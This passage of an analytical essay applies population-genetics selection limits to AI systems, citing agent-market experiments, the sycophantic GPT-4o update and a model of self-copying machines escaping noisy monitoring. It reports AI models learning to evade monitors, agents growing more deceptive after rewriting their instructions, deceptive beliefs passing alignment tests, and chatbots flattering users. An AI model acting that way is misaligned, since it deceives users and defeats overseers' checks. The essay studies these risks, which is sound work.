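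*bits per sample* uses a term from genetics to describe how a simple rule of thumb that earns reward comes up often and grows "until it reaches fixation". A more general approach that the model seldom tries becomes rarer still. Corner-cutting could plausibly spread this way. If a coding model can pass its tests by writing a special case for each one, it may never get enough practice at solving the underlying problem.

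Training can also build strategies that nobody supplied. The same essay mentions AlphaGo, a Go program whose "Move 37" was a new idea to human players. AlphaGo trained against itself, so its opponent was always about as good as it was, and each result gave it close to one bit of information. By the same arithmetic, if a monitor catches about half of a model's rule-breaking during training and the developer penalises only what the monitor catches, the model could learn a lot about avoiding detection.

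### What competition between models adds

Given these amounts, a harmful trait is most likely to originate in training. Pre-training provides the range of things a model can do, and reinforcement learning turns some of them into habits. The goblin metaphors fit this pattern, since OpenAI traced them to a reward it had set without customers' involvement. Competition can then turn one model's quirk into an industry norm, but it provides too few bits to build anything intricate.

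But competition can favour traits that a training reward doesn't measure. Training rewards are usually based on one answer or one task, whereas customers decide over months whether to keep paying. A model that makes its users slightly dependent on it might gain market share even if none of its individual answers scores higher. If such a trait is already common among candidate models, a few bits of selection are enough to spread it.

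The market can also influence what developers train for, which may be its largest effect. Suppose a flattering model outsells its rivals. The sales figures contain only a bit or two of information, but other developers may conclude that users like flattery and start rewarding it. They can then use thousands of bits of information in training to make the trait more subtle and persuasive than it was in the model that first sold well. In Yudkowsky's terms, the bankruptcy test has led to a thousand-bit design. In Harris's model, AI systems do that designing themselves.

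## What happens when populations of AI agents are put under selection?

In one recent experiment, populations of twenty AI agents became much better at arithmetic within 25 rounds when wrong answers cost them money, and much worse when long answers cost them money instead. The second setup had no penalty for wrong answers, and accuracy fell because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. Researchers have reported that competing agents became more deceptive, selfish or cooperative in other experiments. In some of these experiments, however, the agents changed through training or by rewriting their own instructions, and limits on how fast selection can spread traits don't apply to such changes.

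### Two markets for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues ran their simulated market ten times under each of three sets of rules. The agents differed only in their system prompts. Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer to a problem with five-digit numbers. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, a wrong answer cost nothing, but every token of output cost one unit. New agents with reworded copies of successful agents' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. The neutral condition had no payments, and chance alone decided which agents left and which were copied.

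The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't adapt on purpose. Any trend had to come from which prompts survived or from the rewording.

| Average over ten runs | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
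| Agents replaced per run | about 19 | about 50 | 50 |
| Founding lineages left | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

At first, a typical founder lost about 210 units per round in either market and would go bankrupt in the fifth round. To break even, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right in the accuracy market, or use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the token market. By the last round, the average agent was making a profit in the accuracy market but still losing 60 units per round in the token market, which is why the token market kept replacing agents.

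The inherited material is ordinary text, so anyone can read what evolved. Late prompts in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations", and those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

### Do the numbers agree with theory?

The calculations here are not from Pilgrim and colleagues, who don't compare their results with Haldane's formula or the Moran process. Spreading one founder's lineage to all twenty agents takes 4.3 bits, or about 60 losses with random copying and 19 if replacements always copy the favoured lineage. The token market had about 50 losses per run, and one founder's descendants took over in eight of ten runs. A number between 19 and 60 makes sense because the market copied only from the five most profitable agents, who did not always belong to the winning lineage.

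A similar check of the accuracy market treats 37% of the founders as always right and the rest as always wrong. Raising that share to 94% with random copying takes 20 ln(0.94/0.37) ≈ 19 losses, which is how many the market had. The close match is partly luck, because real agents were right some of the time and copying from the five best should have required fewer losses.

The twenty founders' prompts were also all rewordings of the same two-sentence original, so several may have been equally brief. If five were, spreading brevity to the whole population would take only two bits, or about 28 losses with random copying. Chance would then largely decide which of the five left all the descendants.

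Under the Moran process, 50 random replacements should leave about six of twenty founding lineages, close to the 6.7 in the neutral condition. Reaching a single lineage by chance would take about 380 replacements on average, so drift alone is a poor explanation for the token market result.

However, calculating a selection coefficient (s) from the winner's growth would be a mistake, because any measurement that starts by picking the winner will count some of its luck as fitness. Fifty replacements amount to 2.5 generations, and a lineage that grows from 5% to 93% in that time appears to have an s of about 8. The same calculation gives 1.4 for the largest lineage in the neutral condition, where nothing favoured any lineage.

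### Selection or biased rewording?

The rise from 38% to 67% in the neutral condition was not statistically significant with ten runs. But token use also rose, and Pilgrim and colleagues cannot rule out that rewording itself tends to produce prompts with instructions to work more carefully. That tendency would be a positive transmission term in the Price equation.

Other experiments make such a bias plausible. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models rewrite small programs 300 times in a row and kept every valid version, so there was no selection. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the rewrites returned to a program structure that had already appeared. A conventional method that replaces random parts of a program did not converge in this way. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) describes the same kind of drift in ordinary prose.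 Each language model in a chain receives a text from the previous one, and biases too small to notice in one step build up along the chain.

A bias towards careful prompts would make the token market's result more impressive, because selection would have had to overcome it to reach a final accuracy of 10%, compared with 67% in the neutral condition. In the accuracy market, the bias could explain part of the rise to 94%. Accuracy in that market was still significantly higher than in the neutral condition, but token use was not significantly different.

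Rewording probably contributed less to the accuracy market's results than the neutral condition suggests. The neutral condition replaced 50 agents per run, while the accuracy market replaced 19. As a result, an average prompt in the neutral condition's final round had been reworded two or three times since the start, compared with roughly once in the accuracy market.

### Correlated traits

*Correlated traits* are characteristics that change together under selection because they share a cause. In this experiment, token use and accuracy are correlated because the model does long multiplication by writing out the steps. A prompt that forbids the steps saves tokens but produces wrong answers. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation was 0.82. It was about as strong in the neutral condition as in the two markets, so it came from the model and not from the payment rules.

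Accuracy fell in the token market because brief agents survived longer and were also less accurate. In the Price equation, this appears as a negative covariance between accuracy and survival. As a rule of thumb, when selection lowers one trait by one standard deviation, a second trait that has a correlation of 0.82 with the first falls by about 0.82 of its own standard deviations.

Hitchhiking also spreads traits that nobody selected for, but which traits spread depends on which lineage happens to win. If the winning chatbot is bad at arithmetic by coincidence, a second run might produce a winner that is good at it. Correlated traits, however, move in the same direction in nearly every run. All ten runs of the token market ended with lower accuracy than any run of the accuracy market. A developer could therefore tell the two apart by repeating a competition with different founders. Choosing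 another winner can remove a hitchhiking trait, but a correlated trait will return until the developer rewards both traits or changes the mechanism that connects them.

Training a model for one trait can also change traits correlated with it. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models on 1,617 conversations whose answers had been rewritten to be warmer without changing the content. The models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rates were 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The researchers also trained two models on a cold style, and these did about as well as the originals or better.

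All but one small model scored about the same on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics after being made warmer, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem. System prompts that asked for warmth had a similar but weaker effect. The models in this experiment did not compete or reproduce, but if users prefer warm chatbots and warmth is also correlated with errors among competing products, selection for warmth will spread the errors too.

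### When does selection favour aggression?

An early experiment with selection among language-model agents produced opposite results for different models. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had twelve agents play a game in which the recipient of a donation gets twice what the donor gives up. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and this repeated for ten generations. In the best of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of resources that agents donated rose by an average of 4.35% per generation, while in GPT-4o's best run it fell by 1.65%.

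Keeping the richer half of the agents supplies one bit of selection per generation, whichever model they use, but the models differed in how they wrote new strategies. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes could not separate the effect of this bias from that of selection. Initial generosity also seemed to matter. The three Claude populations that learned to cooperate began with average donations of 50% to 54%, and the two that failed began at 44% and 47%.

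Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, isolated selection by keeping the strategies fixed. Four models released in 2025 and 2026 wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other in any one round, but both do better if both cooperate. Populations of twelve agents then went through a Moran process until one attitude had taken over. This design comes from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025).

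In populations that started with four agents of each of three attitudes, the aggressive agents took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt. Chance alone would give 33%. Under the Moran formula, a trait with relative fitness r that starts with i carriers in a population of N takes over with probability (1 − 1/rⁱ)/(1 − 1/rᴺ). With four carriers among twelve agents, a takeover rate of 2% corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and 27% to about 0.95. The measured payoffs roughly matched these values. Aggressive agents earned 45% to 61% as much as cooperative ones in the three cases with a 2% takeover rate, and 92.5% as much in the case with a 27% rate.

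Mistakes weakened the selection against aggression. When a tenth of all moves flipped at random, aggressive agents took over in 14% to 40% of runs. When runs started with eight aggressive agents and had the same error rate, aggressive agents took over in 52% to 77% of them, compared with the 67% expected by chance. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) calculates the outcome of selection directly from the payoffs of matches between agents. When agents couldn't communicate, a population of neutral agents was a stable end point in 86% of draws.

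In one simulation, selfish agents became more common in larger groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users, each of whom chose one of three models and told it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. Users tended to copy others who earned more, so selection worked through imitation. Across three games, 81% to 91% of users in groups of 64 ended up with selfish agents, and the groups achieved 4% to 23% of the possible welfare. In groups of four, 44% to 82% of users ended up with selfish agents, and welfare was 57% to 91% of the possible level.

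One of the games shows why group size matters. Players pay into a common pot, which doubles in value before everyone shares it equally. A contributor gets back half of its own contribution in a group of four, but only 3% in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and their high earnings encourage others to imitate them. Agents in these games see only how many others cooperated, so they can't retaliate against a particular defector as they can in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. The selection coefficient of aggression can therefore be positive or negative, depending on which agents meet and what they know about each other.

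### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated audience members, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between pairs of texts, and El and Zou fine-tuned each model on the texts the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

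Each task used 1,024 products, candidates or news articles. If each choice between two texts carries at most one bit of information, the choices alone supplied up to about 1,000 bits per task, compared with 3.4 bits from picking the best of 27 finished models.

The researchers measured five kinds of harmful content in each of the two models, and it became more common in nine of the ten cases, usually from a low level. Harm and competitive success often rose together, but each sometimes rose without the other. After training on comments, Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained model's in 57.5% of comparisons, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts also won more often after the same training, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. When Qwen trained on sales pitches without the comments, misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to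 1.4%, although its win rate hardly changed.

In a test, real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. If sales matched those preferences exactly and determined which model got copied, s would be 0.28, because 520 is 28% more than the remaining 405. The trained model would then take about 37 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the market. This would raise the share of pitches with misrepresentation only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

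### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also involved no selection, despite its title, because nobody removed unsuccessful agents or copied successful ones. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a contract, each with information about its own true abilities and costs. GPT-4o played both the client, which saw only the agents' public statements, and an auditor with access to the truth. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once.

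When the instructions said nothing about deception, the six models had win rates of 2% to 10% before this revision and 20% to 48% after it. Every model also deceived in a larger share of its conversational turns, with GPT-5's share rising from 64% to 78%. But even before any revision, the auditor found at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in biology means that a population using it can resist invasion by a rare alternative. A single revision by an individual agent doesn't test for that resistance. Agents that reflected with the goal of being honest could also win, and Gemini's won every contract. But the goal did not make these bidders honest, since the auditor counted 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session for Gemini and Kimi after this revision, compared with about 3.7 after revision without that goal.

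The experiment is relevant to speed because revision can spread a trait without eliminating the agents that lack it. If every agent in a population revised its instructions in the same direction after one bad result, the trait could spread to the whole population in one step.

### A simulation of evolving alignment

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies selection in a numerical simulation without any language models. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has one value for how good it looks on an alignment test and another for how much good it actually does. A deceptive belief looks good but does harm. Models with higher test scores leave more successors.

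When a belief's test score was unrelated to its real value, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from 25% at the start to 35% after selection. Selection removes beliefs that look bad, whether or not they are harmful, so deceptive beliefs make up more of what remains. When test score and real value were perfectly correlated, no deceptive beliefs were left. Stronger selection brought the populations to their final state sooner. Without mutations, it barely changed that state, and 19% to 21% of beliefs were deceptive at every strength. Haldane's cost also depends little on the strength of selection.

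In a more realistic version, Eicher drew beliefs from a good, a neutral and a deceptive cluster. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of beliefs, 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. However, the neutral cluster lies so close to zero that some of its beliefs also look good and do harm. The deceptive share therefore started above 10%, and comparing the two percentages overstates its growth.

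Under strong selection, mutation supplied more variation and raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96, while the models' real value stayed slightly negative. Tests that became better at detecting real value over time lowered the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points. Combining them with mutation and new questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered it by 8.7 points. New questions alone slightly lowered the models' real value. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear which combination produced the larger improvement.

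### How closely do these populations resemble real markets?

The experiments give better evidence about the direction of selection than about its speed. Pilgrim and colleagues set the price of a token and the agents' starting money, and they adjusted the population size, the number of rounds and the rewording instruction after a pilot. Because they tuned the setup so that evolution could happen in 25 rounds, we can't infer from it how long evolution would take elsewhere. Willis and colleagues say their simulation shows where selection leads, not when a population would get there. It also leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs, both of which would slow selection.

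The prices in the token market also made accuracy unaffordable. An agent that wrote as much as the final agents in the accuracy market would have lost 343 units per round and gone bankrupt in the third round, even if all its answers were right. Few customers would keep paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues agree that agents this inaccurate seem less likely to succeed where somebody checks the work, but they point out that in some fields nobody can or does. They did not test a market that charges for both tokens and errors, which would be closer to what most businesses face.

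All agents in the arithmetic markets ran on one model, and new variation came from automatically rewording their prompts. Competing AI companies differ in their models, data and prices, and they decide what to change after studying their results. A market with a handful of companies also has fewer independent competitors than the experiment's twenty agents, and each generation takes months.

The experiment is more like deployment than like competition between companies. An operator can run hundreds of agents on one model, have another model reword their prompts, and keep whichever versions cost least per completed task. If the operator counts a task as completed whenever the agent submits something, the payment rule is the same as in the token market.

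## How strongly do users and markets select among deployed AI systems?

User preferences select weakly among AI systems when people have to switch products, and very strongly when a developer tests several versions on its users and gives everyone the winner. Over twelve months in 2025 and 2026, about 26 percentage points of chatbot web traffic shifted between companies, which is fast for a market but slow compared with what a single developer can do. In April 2025, OpenAI took two days to give a more flattering model to the users of ChatGPT, which then had about three quarters of chatbot web traffic.

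### The flattering update

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

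*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose this version. Engineers made many candidates and kept a handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which give different users different versions. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery, and the company chose HH based on the users' response.

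The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, complaints had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That earlier version, GG, also flattered users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to it anyway because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Flattery thus stayed in the default model by hitchhiking on abilities that OpenAI selected for.

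Choosing HH from a handful of finalists supplied only a few bits of selection, far less than training could. In a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, people who worked on GPT-4o say that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained the model on their choices. At up to one bit per choice, that could be millions of bits a day. Early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), so users were evidently rewarding something other than ability.

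### Why a small preference can be enough

In a market, a trait with a selection coefficient of 0.01 needs hundreds of generations to spread. But when a company releases the winner of an A/B test, all its users get it, even if the winner's lead was only just large enough to measure.

Suppose a company tests two versions of an AI system, and 50% of users return each day to one version and 50.5% to the other. With 80,000 users on each version, that difference is twice its standard error. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so the test would need about 0.03% of them. In a market with five independent competitors, chance would affect the outcome far more than an advantage this small.

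Centralised control also made HH easy to remove, since OpenAI still had the older version. But removing HH didn't change what users liked. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that users revolted and that one angry Reddit post got 10,000 upvotes. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

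In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. If rivals kept the same number of users, that would be a selection coefficient (s) of about 0.05 over roughly one generation of two months. In December, Sam Altman asked employees for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT, according to the report that Low reposted. By then OpenAI had changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, so the same signal wouldn't necessarily have the same effect.

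OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, when only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day. That figure is a poor measure of the model's appeal because users had to pay at least $20 a month and select it from a submenu for every new chat. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, people briefed on the decision say OpenAI retired the model partly because the company found its potential for harm difficult to contain. Researchers quoted in the report think all chatbots still flatter users to some extent and GPT-4o was especially prone to it. The Decoder cites SpiralBench, a benchmark that also shows GPT-4o's flattery.

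### Reading selection from market shares

To estimate s from market shares, one reverses the formula for the time a trait takes to spread. A product that goes from 20% to 40% of a market in a year goes from odds of 0.25 to odds of 0.67, so its odds multiply by 2.7. With two-month generations there are six in a year, and

s = 2.7^(1/6) − 1 ≈ 0.18

The table applies this to twelve months of web traffic, using estimates from the analytics company Similarweb reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*.

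| Chatbot | Share at start | Share at end | Odds multiplied by | s per two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 77.6% | 53.7% | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| Gemini | 7.3% | 26.7% | 4.6 | 0.29 |
| Claude | 1.4% | about 8% | 6.1 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek | 6% | 4% | 0.65 | −0.07 |

These coefficients are large by biological standards, but at Gemini's rate, a trait that only Gemini has would take about six years to go from 1% to 99% of traffic.

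An AI system can lose market share while its visits grow. Constantin (2026), in *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, reports that visits to generative AI websites rose 70% to 9.5 billion a month. If the market grew by that much over the same twelve months, ChatGPT's visits rose by about 18%.

The shares also limit how much selection between companies can have changed how common any trait is. Gemini and Claude together gained about 26 percentage points, and no other chatbot gained noticeably. If each company's chatbot kept the same traits all year, no trait could have become more or less common by more than about 26 points. Only a trait that Gemini and Claude shared, and all the others lacked, would have gained that much.

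The same figures give an estimate of σ_w, the spread in relative fitness, which limits how fast selection can change a trait's average. Dividing each chatbot's growth per generation by the market average, and weighting by traffic, gives a σ_w of about 0.09 at the start of the year and 0.15 at the end. It rose because the fast-growing chatbots had gained market share. At these values, selection could change the share of a trait present in half of all traffic by at most five to seven percentage points in two months.

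Shorter periods give less stable estimates. PPC Land reports that Claude's share rose from 6.0% to 8.9% in the month to 26 May 2026. Two such months in a row would imply an s of 1.3, nearly four times the average for the year. Anyone extrapolating from one such month would predict a takeover that probably won't happen.

Estimates of s also depend on how market share is measured. Grok's share of web traffic stayed at around 3%, which implies an s near zero. But its share of the chatbot app market rose from 1.6% to 15.2% in a year, according to Fortune (2026), which implies an s of 0.49. Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* likewise concludes that the apparent leader depends on whether one looks at traffic, apps, advertising or patterns of use.

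Business data need even more care, because a business can pay for several AI providers at once. According to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), 34.4% of businesses using the expense service Ramp paid for Anthropic's products in April 2026 and 32.3% paid for OpenAI's. These percentages aren't shares of a single total, since about 79% of OpenAI's customers on Ramp also paid for Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026). The odds formula doesn't apply when a business adds Anthropic without dropping OpenAI, because it hasn't replaced one with the other.

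Spending data avoid this problem, since each dollar goes to one supplier. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic's share of business spending on access to language models rose from 24% to 40%. If this increase took a year, s was 0.13 per two months.

### What made the winners grow?

None of these coefficients measures the effect of a single trait. Gemini's 0.29 combines the effects of its abilities, price and manner, Google's advertising, and the ease of reaching it from other Google products, so flattery could have helped Gemini, hurt it or made no difference.

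Similarweb (2026) lists a "primary driver" of each chatbot's growth in 2025, which for Claude was a feature called Skills and the release of the Haiku 4.5 model. Axios credits a coding product that went viral early in 2026 with helping Anthropic grow among businesses. Both may be right, since they cover different customers and periods. But they rest mainly on timing, and a company that releases something every few weeks will nearly always have a launch close to any rise in its traffic.

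More precise traffic figures wouldn't solve this, because many traits occur in exactly the same products. Chatbots differ in hundreds of traits, but there are only 2⁵ − 2 = 30 ways for a trait to be present in some of five products and absent from the others. If Gemini and Claude both have good image tools and an apologetic manner, and the other three have neither, we can't tell from market shares alone which trait attracted users.

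Retention is somewhat better evidence of what people think of a product after trying it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* that the share of new Claude users still active after six months rose from 25% to 45%. If users leave at a steady rate, 77% now stay through each two-month generation, up from 63%. Because only 0.46% of traffic was paid, advertising is unlikely to explain most of the growth in visits, but any of Claude's features could have contributed.

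Buyers can respond quickly to the traits they care about. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes the cost of switching between Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools as minimal, and says that services offering cheap open models were among the fastest-growing suppliers on its platform. Low switching costs increase the selection coefficient (s) of any trait that buyers notice, including a low price. They do little to spread traits that buyers can't see, except through hitchhiking.

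An A/B test can isolate one trait if the versions differ in nothing else. HH differed from its predecessor in several ways, so even OpenAI's tests measured the combined appeal of all the changes. OpenAI identified the cause afterwards by examining how it had made the model.

### Change within companies

The average level of a trait in a market can change because companies gain or lose share, or because they alter their products. Economists separate the two when they study productivity. If a company has share p and trait level z, the change in the market average is the sum over companies of

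p Δz + z Δp + Δp Δz

where Δ means the change over the period, and p and z are the starting values. The first term is change *within* companies and the second is the shift *between* them. The third, the cross term, is positive when the companies that gain share also raise their level of the trait.

Suppose that ChatGPT flattered users in 60% of its answers at the start of the year and every other chatbot did so in 40%. ChatGPT's loss of 23.9 points of traffic share would by itself have lowered the market average by 4.8 points. Cutting ChatGPT's own rate to 50% would by itself have lowered it by 7.8 points. Together, the two changes would have lowered the average by 10.2 points, which is 2.4 less than their sum because ChatGPT's improvement applied to a shrinking share of traffic. In this example, a modest revision by the largest company has more effect than a year of unusually rapid switching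 by users.

The economists Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan attributed about half of productivity growth in American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987 to improvements within existing plants. About a quarter came from new plants replacing ones that closed. The pure shift between existing plants made a slightly negative contribution, and the cross term supplied about a third. In American retail in the 1990s, however, they found that nearly all growth in labour productivity came from more productive new shops replacing less productive ones.

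Chatbots probably resemble the factories more than the shops, and change within companies may matter even more for chatbots than for factories. A manufacturer has to refit its plants one at a time, whereas OpenAI could, in a weekend, change the product that hundreds of millions of people use. But the split between change within members of the population and selection among them depends on whether the members are companies or model versions. If they are companies, HH's arrival was a change within OpenAI, and if they are model versions, HH was a new member that displaced GG. The 26-point limit doesn't apply in either case, because it covers only users moving between companies.

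### Family trees of open models

There is direct evidence of how much successors resemble their parents among models that anyone can download and modify. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many records name the parent model, so the researchers could draw family trees, some nearly 40 generations deep. They compared models by their metadata (labels such as licence, language and task) and by their model cards, which describe each model to users.

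Related models were much more alike than random pairs. A fine-tuned model had a different licence from its parent in 15% of cases and a different task in 23%, which makes both traits far less stable than genes. If these changes were independent and never reversed, about half of all lines of descent would keep their founder's licence for four generations, and about a third would keep its task.

Models fine-tuned from the same parent (siblings) resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, because two sets of errors separate siblings and only one separates a child from its parent. For siblings to be more alike, most of them must change in the same way. If each child independently switches to the same new label with probability m, two siblings match with probability m² + (1 − m)², while a child matches its parent with probability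 1 − m. Siblings therefore match more often only when m is above one half. When m is 0.8, siblings match 68% of the time, and a child matches its parent 20% of the time.

Licences and tasks change too rarely to produce this pattern alone, so other labels must be responsible. Some of the resemblance between siblings may be an artefact of record-keeping, because a fine-tuned model's metadata includes a tag naming its parent, which siblings share by definition. However, Laufer and colleagues found the same general trends when they compared model cards instead of metadata.

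Several traits drifted in a consistent direction:

- Licences moved from restrictive or commercial terms towards permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's licence. The researchers could rank the 20 most common licences so that 84% of changes went the same way along the ranking.
- Language support narrowed from many languages to few, usually English.
- Model cards shrank to about half the length of the parent's card, and about 30% of derived models had cards with wording that marked them as automatically generated.

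Laufer and colleagues interpret these drifts as signs of pressure from markets or from developers' habits. In the Price equation, though, an average change from parent to child belongs to the transmission term. The selection term would depend on whether, for example, models with permissive licences leave more descendants than others. The drift towards English could come from demand for English products, or from many developers having English training data at hand. Model cards may be getting shorter because software fills them in automatically.

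The study covers labels and documents, and a model's licence has little to do with how it behaves toward users, so the results are weak evidence about whether flattery or deception would persist in the same family trees. But they show that a trait can change consistently across thousands of independent developers without selection, if the developers share tools and incentives.

### Can prices stop a machine that favours itself?

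So far, people have made all the copies of AI systems. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) ask whether a competitive market would keep AI systems useful if the systems produced their own successors. In their model, each firm buys electricity to run one machine, whose software contains a number, h. The first h units of the machine's output go into new machines with the same software, and the rest becomes goods for people. In an efficient economy, h is 1, so each machine replaces itself once and the rest of its output goes to consumers. A copying error can then produce a few machines with h slightly above 1.

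If buyers can read the software, prices can stop these mutants. When machines with h above 1 have a price of zero, a firm gains nothing from the extra copies and won't buy enough electricity to make them. Transparency alone isn't enough, because the mutants would still spread if buyers paid the same price for every machine. But at least one set of market prices keeps the efficient economy stable.

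Ely and Szentes then assume that buyers see only a noisy signal, equal to the number of copies a machine made plus a random error between −a and a. Normal machines make one copy, so their signals lie between 1 − a and 1 + a. Buyers treat every machine in that range as normal, since mutants are extremely rare. In the worst case for a mutant, buyers destroy all its copies whenever its signal is above the range. Its growth per generation is then

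h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is at most x. With h at 1, the result is exactly 1. Raising h by a small amount ε increases the number of copies by ε. It also creates a risk of detection, but a mutant that close to normal is caught only if the error is almost as large as it can be. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability density of the error is continuous, so it falls to zero at the edge of the range. The risk of detection is therefore much smaller than ε when ε is small, and the mutant spreads.

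This is true for any nonzero a, however small. In the model's only stable outcome, machines use all the electricity to make more machines and people get no goods.

The result requires machines that copy their own software, copying errors that produce slightly different versions, and buyers who judge machines by their output without inspecting the software. It also depends on the shape of the noise. If the noise were uniform between −a and a, its density would not fall to zero at the edge, and the chance of detection would be ε/(2a). If a were also below one half, the risk would outweigh the gain, and a buyer could keep mutants from spreading by destroying every machine with a signal above the range.

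The theorem is about stability and gives no speed, but one can calculate a speed by choosing a particular kind of noise. Suppose the error has a triangular density, highest at zero and falling linearly to zero at −a and a. The chance of detection is then ε²/2a², and the most successful mutant has an ε of about a² and an advantage of about a²/2. When a is 0.1, the advantage is 0.005, and the mutants need about 930 generations to become a hundred times as common. When a is 0.01, they need about 92,000. In this example, making monitoring ten times as precise gives people a hundred times as long to find another remedy, though it doesn't make the economy stable.

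Today's chatbots don't meet the model's conditions, because developers choose which versions to copy and can test them directly. Still, GPT-4o's two flattering versions show how a smaller deviation can last longer. Users objected to HH's heavy flattery within two days. GG was milder and, apart from that weekend, stayed the default from late March until GPT-5 replaced it in August. Imperfect monitoring may explain why OpenAI released GG, but not why it kept GG after April. By then Altman had publicly called the last couple of updates too sycophantic, and the company still wanted GG's other improvements.

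## Where does the analogy between genes and AI systems break down?

The limits on selection follow from arithmetic, so they apply to AI systems as well as genes, but they limit only selection. A trait can also spread among AI systems when developers retrain or redesign them, or when rivals train on their answers, even if no system fails. Other differences from genes, such as exact copying, change how much selection itself can achieve.

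### Copying without errors

Genes mutate, so a species needs selection just to stay as it is. Suppose each copy of an AI system picked up an average of one new harmful error, at random. Only 37% of copies would have no new errors, so error-free systems would have to make 2.7 times as many copies as the average system to keep their share of the population. That would require 1.44 bits of selection per generation. An operator who keeps half the population applies only one bit of selection, so their share would shrink.

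Computers copy files exactly. An operator can compare checksums, short numbers calculated from the whole file, and discard any copy whose checksum differs from the original's. Selection then doesn't have to remove copying errors, so all of it can go towards spreading new traits. The limit on how much information selection can maintain also disappears, since in Watkins's analysis of plain copying that limit is inversely proportional to the error rate. The number of bits selection can add per generation stays the same, because log₂(1/f) depends only on the fraction f that the operator keeps.

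Errors also influence which designs win. Harris reviews a biological model called "survival of the flattest", in which fitness has a peak and falls as an organism's traits move away from their best values. Mutation scatters the offspring around the peak, so a population there grows each generation by a factor of only

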